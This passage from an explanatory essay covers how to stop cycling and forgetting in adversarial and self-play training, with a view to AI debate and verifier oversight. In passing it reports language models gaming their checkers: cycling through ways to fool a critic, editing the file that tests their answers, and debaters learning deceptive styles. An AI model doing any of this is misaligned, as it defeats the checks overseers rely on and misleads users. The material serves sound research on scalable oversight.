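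On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the moving average cut the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far generated images are from real ones, from 16.8 to 12.6. The plain average barely helped, cutting it to 16.6. On ImageNet, the moving average improved the score from 24.6 to 21.8, but the plain average worsened it to 26.8. Yazıcı and colleagues suspect that the weights wander between regions during training, so a long average combines networks that are too different to average well. These results count against applying the theorem's equal-weighted average directly to weights.

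The cycling is visible in a toy experiment where the real data formed 16 clusters on a grid. Without averaging, the generator left out some clusters, then covered them while dropping others. The averaged generator covered the clusters more evenly and steadily, and its distance from the real data was 40% lower.

The moving average shrinks a cycle without ending it, as Yazıcı and colleagues proved for the xy game in continuous time. Longer cycles shrink less. With β = 0.999, the average spans about 1,000 steps, so a cycle of 250 steps shrinks to 4% of its width, while one of 10,000 steps keeps 85%. Trainers who don't know how long a cycle lasts can keep several averages with different values of β in the same run and compare them.

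Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for a strategy game in which each player sees only part of the map. In three large runs, they regularly tested the averaged weights against the current ones over 500 games. The averaged weights lost at first because they still contained much of the untrained network. From 4,000 iterations onwards, they were ahead in every test in every run, by a mean of 65 Elo points, which corresponds to winning 59% of games. At 39,000 iterations, the lead was 32 points, or about 55% of games.

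Straka and colleagues suggest that averaging works partly because the average retains behaviour against opponents the current network no longer meets. If so, averaging could help a debater that is forgetting how to refute old lies. But averaging also smooths out the noise of individual updates, which would help even without a cycle, and they leave open why it works. Beating the current network is also weaker evidence than low exploitability.

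### Anticipating the opponent

The players in the xy game circle because each responds to where the other *is*. The extragradient method has each respond to where the other is about to be. Both take a trial step, look at the gradients there, then return to their starting points and take the real step using those gradients. With step size η, the update becomes

x ← x − ηy − η²x

y ← y + ηx − η²y.

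The extra terms pull both players towards zero. Each step multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by 1 − η² + η⁴. With η = 0.1, the distance after 100 steps is 0.61 times its starting value, compared with 1.64 times for simultaneous steps.

Optimistic gradient descent gets nearly the same result from one gradient per step. It estimates the next gradient as twice the current gradient minus the previous one, which is exact if the latest change repeats. The distance after 100 steps is again about 0.61. Using only one gradient per step matters in a debate run because each gradient requires a fresh batch of debates.

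The inward pull of extragradient weakens as the step size shrinks, just as the outward drift did. Extragradient steps shrink the loop by about 27% per revolution at η = 0.1 but by only 3% at η = 0.01. A trainer who lowers the learning rate for stability, as Kenton and colleagues did, would also lose most of the benefit of extragradient.

Noise is a more serious obstacle. *On the Impossibility of Convergence of Mixed Strategies with No Regret Learning* (2020) proves that, for a broad class of learning rules with the best possible regret, including optimistic variants, the players' mixed strategies cannot converge in competitive two-by-two games if they see only each other's sampled actions. Debaters in training also see only their opponent's sampled arguments, not the full set of probabilities. *On Last-Iterate Convergence Beyond Zero-Sum Games* (2022) reports that even without noise, guarantees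 for the last iterate are missing outside two-player zero-sum games and a few other classes.

Optimism helped little in the GAN experiments. On the 16 clusters, an optimistic version of the Adam optimiser ended slightly further from the real data than the ordinary baseline. Averaging its weights improved the result, which Yazıcı and colleagues take as a sign that training was still cycling.

### Adding friction

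A penalty on distance from some fixed point supplies the friction that the xy game lacks. If each player pays a cost of τ/2 times the square of its own number, then in continuous time

x′ = −y − τx

y′ = x − τy,

and the distance from equilibrium shrinks as e^(−τt). The players rotate as fast as before, but inwards. With τ = 0.1, each revolution roughly halves the distance. Simultaneous steps now converge too, provided η is below 2τ/(1 + τ²).

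This penalty leaves the equilibrium in place only because it pulls towards zero, where the equilibrium already is. The slope penalty that Mescheder and colleagues recommend for GANs also leaves the equilibrium in place, at least in the Dirac-GAN. It penalises the discriminator for a steep slope on real data, and that slope is zero at the Dirac-GAN's equilibrium. Penalising the discriminator alone is enough there. With a penalty of strength γ, both players spiral in at a rate of γ/2, as long as γ is below 2. An equivalent for debate would need a quantity that trainers can measure and that is known to be zero when play is honest.

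Without such a quantity, the penalty has to pull towards a strategy that trainers choose in advance. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, call this strategy the magnet and the method magnetic mirror descent. At each step, the new policy π maximises

expected reward − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, πₜ).

Here ρ is the magnet and πₜ is the current policy. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average over actions drawn from π of the logarithm of π's probability for the action divided by the other policy's. The middle term pulls π towards the magnet with strength α, and the last term keeps the step small.

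Sokota and colleagues proved that in two-player zero-sum games the last iterate converges to the equilibrium of the penalised game. If all rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the step size η is at most the penalty strength α, each update divides the divergence from that equilibrium by at least 1 + ηα. When η and α are both 0.1, halving the divergence takes at most 70 updates. When both are 0.01, it takes at most about 6,900, so a penalty ten times weaker can require a hundred times as many updates. Without a penalty, the guarantee no longer holds, and the players' strategies can cycle or diverge.

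The penalty changes the equilibrium. If the magnet assigns every action equal probability, the players randomise more than they should, and *NashDreamer* (2026) notes that their exploitability then never reaches zero. Trainers can weaken the penalty over time or keep moving the magnet towards the current policy. Both variants approached the original equilibrium in the small games that Sokota and colleagues tested, but *NashDreamer* reports no known convergence proof for either.

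### DeepNash and Stratego

Stratego is a board game in which players hide the identity of their pieces, so good play includes bluffing. DeepNash, which DeepMind introduced in 2022, learned it by self-play, without searching ahead during games. Its learning method, Regularised Nash Dynamics, repeats three steps:

1. Change the rewards so that each player pays for departing from a reference policy and gains when its opponent departs from one. The game stays zero-sum.
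2. Train until play settles at the equilibrium of the changed game.
3. Make that equilibrium the new reference, and start again.

The changed rewards prevent cycling within each stage, and the moving reference brings the final result close to an equilibrium of the original game. DeepNash reached the all-time top three on Gravon, an online platform with expert human players, whereas earlier programs had barely reached amateur level. *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a later program that surpassed human players and learned through magnetic mirror descent.

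These are the best demonstrations that regularised self-play can work at scale in a game where good players must randomise. But neither program's exact exploitability is known, and the Go programs that lost to weak adversaries are a reason not to assume that a strong program is hard to exploit.

### Simple methods against elaborate ones

Researchers long assumed that ordinary reinforcement learning would fail in games with hidden information, so they built more elaborate solvers based on fictitious play or on minimising regret at every decision. Rudolph and colleagues tested that assumption in five games small enough to calculate exploitability exactly, though each has millions of distinct situations. The games were a version of liar's dice and four variants of Hex and noughts and crosses in which players cannot see each other's moves.

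They tuned seven algorithms with equal effort, over 7,000 training runs in all. Three were policy-gradient methods, which directly raise the probability of actions that did better than expected: magnetic mirror descent, PPO (proximal policy optimisation, widely used to train language models) and a relative of PPO. None of the more elaborate solvers outperformed these three, and most did much worse. The method behind DeepNash came close in some cases but usually did worse.

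In earlier experiments by Sokota and colleagues, PPO's exploitability did not reliably fall during training, but they ran PPO with default settings while tuning magnetic mirror descent. In the later comparison, Rudolph and colleagues started PPO with a larger entropy bonus than is usual for tasks without an opponent. This bonus has much the same effect as a uniform magnet, so the later results do not show that unregularised self-play converges.

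Four of the five games are similar, each family of elaborate solvers had one representative, and all runs stopped at ten million steps. Rudolph and colleagues stress that they haven't proved their hypothesis. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) improves on the policy-gradient methods they tested, reporting a variant with exploitability over 15% lower than that of PPO-type methods and magnetic mirror descent. Rudolph and colleagues' comparison suggests that debate trainers can keep their usual algorithms if they regularise strongly enough and measure exploitability.

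### The penalty language models already have

Reinforcement learning for language models commonly includes a KL penalty for diverging from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. The penalty is meant to stop the model from drifting into strange text that scores well. In a game, it also pulls the model's strategy back towards the reference model, so it may already damp cycling somewhat in many oversight runs.

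The cost depends on how honest the reference is. Suppose debaters can only be honest or lie, and honesty beats lying 60–40. With a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, honesty earns 0.2 more than lying whatever the opponent does, so full honesty is the only equilibrium. With a KL penalty of strength α, the equilibrium satisfies

odds of honesty = reference's odds of honesty × e^(0.2/α).

| Reference's honesty | α = 0.2 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.05 |
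|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 65% | 93% |
| 50% | 73% | 88% | 98% |
| 90% | 96% | 99% | over 99% |

Training moves the model in the right direction in every case, but with a strong penalty for deviating from a dishonest reference policy, the model still lies often, even when the game's true equilibrium involves no lying.

In the three-style game, the penalty can raise or lower honesty, depending on the reference. With α = 0.1, a reference that is honest 80% of the time, and otherwise splits evenly between the two deceptive styles, moves the equilibrium from 50% honest to about 63%. A reference that is honest 20% of the time moves it to about 39%. With α = 0.01, the equilibrium stays very close to 50% for both references, and in continuous time small loops still lose about a third of their width with each revolution. A light penalty may therefore damp a cycle while barely moving the equilibrium,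 if noise in training doesn't keep widening the cycle.

The KL penalty doesn't necessarily protect skills that have fallen out of use, because trainers estimate it from the text the model writes during training. If opponents have stopped lying, no transcript contains a lie to refute, so the estimated penalty doesn't rise when the model loses the ability to refute one. Sokota and colleagues also describe a version of their method that penalises the distance between weights. This penalty would cover unused skills too, but it would apply just as bluntly to everything else the model has learned.

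### Nash learning from human feedback

Some alignment methods use this game theory directly. In 2023, Munos, Valko and colleagues proposed *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* as an alternative to scoring each answer with a single number. A preference model estimates how often people would prefer one answer to another. The method then trains towards a policy whose answers are preferred at least half the time, on average, to those of any rival policy. Such a policy exists even when preferences form loops, because a policy can randomise among answers.

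Nash-MD trains a language model in a game between two copies of itself, with a KL penalty on each copy for diverging from a reference policy. The model trains against a blend of its current policy and the reference, and the last iterate converges to the equilibrium of the penalised game. This suits language models because storing and sampling from every past checkpoint would be cumbersome.

Two papers from 2025 present methods that converge faster by anticipating the opponent. *Extragradient Preference Optimization*, by Zhou, Fazel and Du, proves that the distance to the penalised equilibrium shrinks by a constant factor per step, and proves a slower rate for the original game. *Accelerating Nash Learning from Human Feedback via Mirror Prox*, by Tiapkin and colleagues, proves a similar constant-factor rate for the penalised equilibrium that doesn't depend on the number of possible answers.

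Like most theorems on cycling, the proofs treat the policy as a table of probabilities that each update can set freely. The game is also simpler than debate because neither copy reads or answers what the other wrote. The equilibrium contains whatever the preference model favours, so if people prefer flattering falsehoods to unwelcome truths, a model that converges faster will learn to produce those falsehoods sooner.

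### Can debaters learn what the judge will accept?

All these results take the game's rewards as given. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) object in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that debate is supposed to be a *training* method, and debaters start out not knowing which arguments the judge accepts. An equilibrium therefore helps little unless the debaters can find it.

In their model, each round brings a new yes-or-no question. The Proposer picks an answer, the Proposer and Responder choose arguments from a finite list, and a fixed verifier gives a verdict. Both debaters know a set of possible verifiers but not which one they face, and they never see the true answer. For each question, only the true answer has a line of argument that the verifier will accept whatever the Responder says. A mistake is a round in which the Proposer picks the wrong answer, so counting mistakes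 measures accuracy, not honesty.

Lechner and colleagues first let the debaters cooperate, choosing both sides' arguments to learn as much as possible about the verifier. They prove that the lowest limit on mistakes a deterministic learner can guarantee, over any number of rounds, equals what they call the debate learning dimension of the set of verifiers. If this dimension is infinite, no deterministic learner can guarantee a finite limit.

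Opposed debaters can do much worse. In one example with a single question and two possible arguments, the first argument makes the verifier give the right answer, and the second makes it adopt whatever answer the Responder indicates. If the Responder always indicates the Proposer's answer, a Proposer with the wrong answer can win by using the second argument. With probability 1/4, the Proposer starts with the wrong answer and the second argument. Because it wins, it has no incentive to change and stays wrong permanently.

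That Responder does its job badly, but it still counts as optimal if debaters only minimise their worst-case losses, because in the worst case the Proposer cannot be refuted and every Responder loses every round. Lechner and colleagues therefore propose judging the Responder by its regret, the number of rounds it lost in which the Proposer could have been refuted. The number of mistakes is then at most the sum of the two debaters' regrets, and in this example it averages no more than 1.5. But in another of their examples, debaters that minimise regret are wrong in half of all rounds in the worst case, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake.

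These results show that the right answers are learnable under strong assumptions, but not that self-play will learn them. The optimal cooperative learner keeps track of every verifier consistent with all past verdicts, so it never forgets and cannot cycle as a network trained by gradient steps can. Arcadia Alignment and Kenton and colleagues did test real models, but they kept their debaters opposed.

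The assumption of a reliable verifier is also essential. If k verdicts are wrong and the debate learning dimension is d, then for some sets of verifiers every learner makes a number of mistakes proportional to k × d. A randomised strategy for cooperating debaters makes at most 16kd mistakes on average. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the true answers, the rate of mistakes added by wrong labels eventually approaches the rate of wrong labels. In debate, each wrong verdict can cause several mistakes, however long training continues, because the learner never sees true answers that would show the judge was wrong.

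## Training against past opponents

Even with averaging and regularisation, each player learns only from its current opponent, so it can forget how to beat strategies that the opponent has dropped. Trainers can guard against this by keeping old opponents, or at least their outputs, in the training data.

### How a discriminator forgets

The problem is easiest to see in GANs. Thanh-Tung and Tran (2018), in *Catastrophic forgetting and mode collapse in GANs*, trained a small GAN on data from eight clusters arranged in a circle. The generator put nearly all its output in one region. When the discriminator learned to reject that region, the generator moved further round the circle, and this repeated indefinitely. At step 3,500, the discriminator classified the fakes from step 3,000 as real.

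They identify two causes of this forgetting. Each update uses only the current fakes, so the discriminator gains nothing by continuing to reject older ones. What it learns from the current fakes may also be useless or misleading for judging older ones. In an experiment with handwritten digits, moving away from a real image in one direction lowered the discriminator's score at step 100,000 but raised it at step 200,000. Forgetting was milder in a convolutional network trained on faces.

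Liang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem*, reached a similar diagnosis and tried to protect what the discriminator had learned. At regular intervals, their method estimates how much each weight matters to the discriminator's performance. It then adds a penalty for changing the important ones:

penalty = (λ/2) Σ Sᵢ (θᵢ − θ̄ᵢ)²

Here θᵢ is the current value of weight i, θ̄ᵢ is an average of its past values, Sᵢ is its accumulated importance, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Older contributions fade, so the penalty doesn't keep the discriminator close to its poor early versions. The method improved the images and captions the GANs produced.

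This penalty is more selective than one on all weight changes, because it leaves unimportant weights free to change. It requires storing two extra numbers per weight, or 14 billion for a model with seven billion weights.

### Storing old outputs

In 2017, GAN researchers had already used a simpler remedy, filling half of each discriminator batch with fakes generated earlier in training. Old fakes remain useful because their labels stay correct. Wrong solutions to mathematics problems also stay wrong, so people training a verifier can keep reusing labels that were expensive to collect.

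*Escaping the Verifier* applies this to language models. Its critic compares an expert's answer with the model's own, and half of the pairs come from a store of everything the model has written during training. The critic reuses only the text of the old pairs and judges them afresh.

When the researchers removed the store, the accuracy of a model with 1.5 billion parameters on a set of mathematics problems fell from 41.3% to 35.4%, about the same as after ordinary fine-tuning on the expert answers (35.7%). This was the largest loss from removing any one of the method's five main components. The critic's reward began to oscillate severely after about 300 steps, and the critic eventually scored every comparison as a tie, which left the model with nothing to learn from. The researchers evaluated the best checkpoint of each run, so accuracy was probably below 35.4% by the end of training.

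They report that the model cycled through a fixed set of ways to fool the critic. This is stronger evidence of cycling than any debate run provides. However, the published curve shows only the critic's reward, not which strategies came back. The margins of error, just under two percentage points for each accuracy figure, also leave out variation between training runs.

The store did not remove all oscillation. The poetry run described earlier used it, and its rewards still rose and fell.

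Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) also evaluated a store in *Code-A1*. They trained one model to write programs and another to write tests that the programs would fail. For each problem, a "Mistake Book" keeps the tests that earlier programs failed, and a new program's reward depends equally on these and on new tests. Without the Mistake Book, the smallest model's accuracy fell from 72.7% to 69.7% on one benchmark and rose slightly on another. Its average over three benchmarks fell by 1.2 points.

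This is weak evidence about cycling. The run lasted 111 steps and the first pass through the problems took 38, so the model trained on each problem only about three times. The Mistake Book also drops a test once the current programs pass it, so it wouldn't catch a bug that returned.

*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model for correct answers that a discriminator classifies as human-written or other example answers. Half of the model's answers in each discriminator batch come from a store of recent correct answers, and half from a random sample of all correct answers so far. The long-term sample retains examples of abandoned tricks, which eventually disappear from the recent store. If a model used one trick for the first tenth of training and then dropped it, the trick would still make up about 10% of the long-term sample at the end of training, and about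 5% of the model's answers in each batch.

Damani and colleagues adopted the stores to reduce cycling and forgetting, but their main comparisons vary the reward, the discriminator's input and the KL penalty, not the stores, so the stores' own contribution is unknown. In one task, the model could cheat by editing the file that tested its answer. Cheating increased around step 30, then soon fell to almost nothing, probably because the discriminator had learned to recognise it. When trained by reinforcement learning without a discriminator, the model cheated in over 96% of its answers, even with a KL penalty. The researchers say they reduced the instability of adversarial training but did not eliminate it.

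### When memory only adds delay

One of their story-writing runs suggests a limit to what a store can do. When the discriminator read whole stories instead of summaries, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the model's stories swung widely. This run presumably used the stores, since it differed from the main one only in what the discriminator read.

A store of past opponents helps only if the learner can respond to old and new tricks at the same time. A verifier, for example, can learn to spot both a missing condition and an arithmetic error. But the lessons conflict for a discriminator that has learned only "longer means fake", which it has to unlearn when the stories become too short. A flexible enough discriminator could learn to reject both extremes, but a simpler one would keep switching between the two rules.

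The Dirac-GAN from an earlier section is the extreme case, because its discriminator has only one parameter, the slope ψ. Suppose half of its fakes are current, at θ, and half come from a store of all past fakes, whose average is m. In continuous time,

θ′ = −ψ

ψ′ = (θ + m)/2.

The store's average lags behind the generator, so the discriminator reacts late. This delay makes the players spiral away from equilibrium instead of circling it at a constant distance, as they would without the store. Their distance from equilibrium grows roughly in proportion to the square root of training time.

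Small loops in the inspection game widen in the same way if half the claims the verifier trains on are old. The verifier keeps checking after the prover has become honest, and keeps trusting after the prover has started deceiving again. It can still check claims, but checking reduces its reward, and it misjudges when that is worthwhile.

### Keeping the opponents themselves

Text from past games contains no responses to a new opponent, so trainers may need to store the old players too. Fictitious self-play, which Johannes Heinrich, Marc Lanctot and David Silver proposed in 2015, adapts fictitious play to agents that learn. In each round, a player uses reinforcement learning to train an approximate best response to its opponent's average past strategy. It also trains a second model to imitate all its own best responses so far, and this model becomes its new average strategy. A common shortcut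 is to save checkpoints during training and choose one at random as the opponent for each game.

A random choice gives weak early checkpoints as much weight as strong later ones. Policy-space response oracles, which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, calculate the weights instead. Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *COvolve*, describe the method for two players, which in its symmetric form runs as follows:

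1. Keep a pool of strategies for each player.
2. Play every strategy in one pool against every strategy in the other, and record the average results in a payoff table.
3. Calculate the equilibrium of the table, which gives each strategy in a pool a probability.
4. Train a new best response to the opponent's equilibrium mix, add it to the pool and return to step 2.

The process can stop when a new best response does no better than the existing mix.

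In the invented debate game, suppose the pool starts with honest argument alone. The best response is emotive attack, which wins 60% of debates against it, so the equilibrium of the two-strategy pool is to attack every time. The best response to that is overwhelming detail. Once all three strategies are in the pool, the equilibrium is the familiar mix of 50% honest argument, 25% emotive attack and 25% overwhelming detail. Nothing beats this mix, so the process stops. A debater that kept only its latest strategy would return to honest argument and start the loop again.

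Real debaters have far more than three strategies, and the pool may have to include much of a loop before its equilibrium is hard to exploit. Each addition takes a training run, so 20 rounds with separate pools of writers and critics would take 40 runs and produce a table of 400 pairings. Measuring each win rate to within about three percentage points takes 1,000 debates per pairing, or 400,000 for the whole table. Starting from an existing checkpoint can save training time, but it may make the new strategy too similar to the old ones.

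### AlphaStar's league

The best-known system trained against an opponent pool is AlphaStar, which DeepMind introduced in 2019 to play the strategy game StarCraft II. DeepMind trained three kinds of agent together and periodically saved copies of each as permanent opponents.

*Main agents* are the ones meant for use. They played 35% of their games against current main agents, 50% against past players from the whole league, and 15% against past exploiters and against past main agents that they could no longer beat. *Main exploiters* trained mostly against the current main agents to find their weaknesses. *League exploiters* looked for weaknesses shared by the whole league. The designers sometimes reset exploiters to their starting weights, since an exploiter only has to find a weakness, not be good at the game in general.

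When a main agent played past opponents, it more often faced those it was likely to lose to. One such rule makes the chance of choosing an opponent proportional to the square of the agent's chance of losing to it. If the agent beats three opponents 90%, 50% and 20% of the time, it faces them in about 1%, 28% and 71% of these games. The agent therefore spends little time on opponents it already beats, but if it starts losing to one of them, it soon faces that opponent more often.

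AlphaStar's designers also compared training methods in a simplified version of the game. Agents trained by plain self-play reached a high Elo rating but forgot more, as measured by an agent's lowest win rate against its own past versions. Adding exploiters made the main agents stronger and the league as a whole harder to exploit.

The full league trained 12 agents at once, each using 32 of Google's specialised AI chips for 44 days, and produced almost 900 saved players. It reached Grandmaster level, the top rank of human play. That result supports using populations of agents in a game with many competing styles, but the rules of StarCraft decide who wins, so no agent can gain by persuading a judge.

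### Populations written by language models

*COvolve* is a recent version of policy-space response oracles in which a language model writes the players. The model writes both Python programs that navigate mazes, steer through obstacles or drive a simulated car, and new environments in which the current programs should fail. After each round, Sygkounas and colleagues test every program in every environment, usually over 100 episodes, and calculate the mix of programs with the best success rate in its worst environment. The model designs the next environment to defeat this mix and writes the next program for the newest environment.

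As training went on, the latest program did worse in older environments, while the equilibrium mix largely kept its success rate. This forgetting differs from a neural network's because each program is a rewritten version of the last and the language model's weights don't change. The experiment supports keeping old strategies to maintain performance, but it gives no evidence about honesty because the players don't make claims that could be true or false.

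*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes preliminary self-play runs for safety training at OpenAI. A player trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow class of strategies, whereas training against many defenders kept its strategies varied.

### A pool for provers and debaters

In a prover–verifier game, the trainers could store every labelled solution and train the verifier on a mixture of old and new ones, as Kirchner and colleagues did. The prover could also face past verifiers. If it trains only against the latest one, it may spend much of its training exploiting a weakness that earlier verifiers didn't have. Past verifiers take relatively little storage when they are much smaller than the prover.

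In a debate with one solution and one critique, the trainers could store past solutions and sometimes give the critic an old one. The critic would write a new critique, and the judge would give a new verdict. Only the critic would learn from that debate, because the current solution writer had no part in it. This would give the critic practice against lies that the current writer has abandoned.

The writer cannot train against old critiques in the same way, because a critique of one solution seldom applies to another. The trainers would have to keep the critic's old checkpoints and have them respond to each new solution. If one network plays both roles, each saved checkpoint supplies an old writer as well as an old critic. Debates with several turns also require the old writers, because they have to defend their solutions against the new critic's objections.

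Trainers might use current opponents in half of a run's debates and past ones in the rest, which requires no extra training runs. The main drawbacks are the storage, the computing needed to run several models, and fewer debates against current opponents in each batch. Trainers could also add an exploiter, such as a second critic that looks only for weaknesses in the current writer. The exploiter would need its own training, but it could also serve as the exploitability test described earlier.

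AlphaStar's rule for choosing difficult opponents doesn't transfer easily to debate. A StarCraft agent that keeps losing to an old opponent has a weakness to fix, but a critic that loses to an old solution may have been given a correct one. Training the critic more often on the solutions it loses to would then push it to find convincing objections to correct answers. Trainers with labels could apply the rule only to solutions known to be wrong, but without labels, drawing old solutions at random seems safer.

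A pool of past opponents also reflects the judge's blind spots. If every past critic won through emphatic language, a writer trained against all of them would learn to withstand emphatic language, but the judge would be no better at assessing mathematics. The pool could even make matters worse by preserving tricks that the current players had dropped.

### What to deploy from a population

The simplest choice is to use the population only for training and deploy one model, as AlphaStar's designers did with their main agents. If honest argument beats every alternative before the judge, a single model can be both honest and hard to exploit, and training against past opponents may help it stay that way.

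Another choice is to deploy the whole pool and draw one member for each conversation. The sampling weights then matter a great deal. Sygkounas and colleagues tested three ways of using their programs on standard tasks not used in training. The table shows average scores out of 1.

| Test | Latest program | Uniform random draw | Draw from equilibrium mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with six rooms | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
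| Large maze with a key and door | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Maze with a locked room | 1.00 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Driving in a new town | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.71 |

The uniform draw did badly because it often chose a weak early program. The equilibrium mix was no better than the latest program in the mazes, which were easier than those in training. It scored higher in the driving test, 0.71 against 0.62, but each figure came from only two training runs, so the difference could easily be chance. Theorems about averaging support a uniform draw over a long run of a no-regret learner, but they don't cover a short series of improving programs like this one.

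A third choice is to distil the pool by training one model to imitate its members in proportion to their equilibrium weights. The single model takes fewer resources to run than a pool and gives every user the same model. But it has the weaknesses of imitation described in the previous section, and it copies the dishonest members along with the honest ones.

The right choice depends on which player the developer wants to use. A deployed critic or verifier needs to be hard to exploit because models may try to fool it, and a random draw makes it harder for them to prepare for a particular checker. For a writer that answers users' questions, honesty matters more than winning debates. In the three-style game, the equilibrium pool deceives half the time. A developer who could identify its honest member should deploy that member alone, even though it loses 60% of debates against emotive attack,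 because users aren't trying to beat it.

However, the developer cannot identify the honest member from the payoff table, which records only who wins. Overwhelming detail is the strategy with the highest average score in that game. The developer would need labelled questions or some other check on honesty. If debate training continued after deployment, the reward would also push the chosen model away from honesty whenever its opponents used emotive attack.

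### Is a population worth the cost?

In smaller games, Rudolph and colleagues' regularised policy-gradient methods did at least as well as specialised game solvers, which is a reason not to start with the most elaborate method. Debate trainers would need a lot of computing power for a full population, and they would have to estimate its payoff table with a fallible judge.

But regularisation may damp a cycle without preserving a critic's ability to refute lies that no longer appear in training. *Escaping the Verifier* includes a light KL penalty in its standard settings. Assuming the test without a store kept this penalty, the penalty alone did not prevent the oscillation. The paper did not test a stronger one.

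Training against past opponents stopped Hernandez and colleagues' agents from cycling and helped KataGo keep beating its old adversaries, but Tseng and colleagues could still train a new adversary to beat KataGo. This training protects against tricks that have already appeared, while finding new ones takes exploiters or new attacks. In debate, it also takes a judge who can recognise the truth when someone points it out.

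For most debate runs, a store of old solutions and a few saved critics therefore seem a better first step than a full population. They take few resources, they address the forgetting that Irving and colleagues predicted, and trainers can remove them in a comparison run to measure their effect. Neither the DeepMind debate runs nor the Qwen experiment used a population. In their main runs, each debater trained against the current version of its opponent. Kirchner and colleagues came closer to using a population, but only on the verifier's side, and they restarted both players in every round. These experiments therefore cannot show whether training against past opponents would make a debater's honesty more stable.
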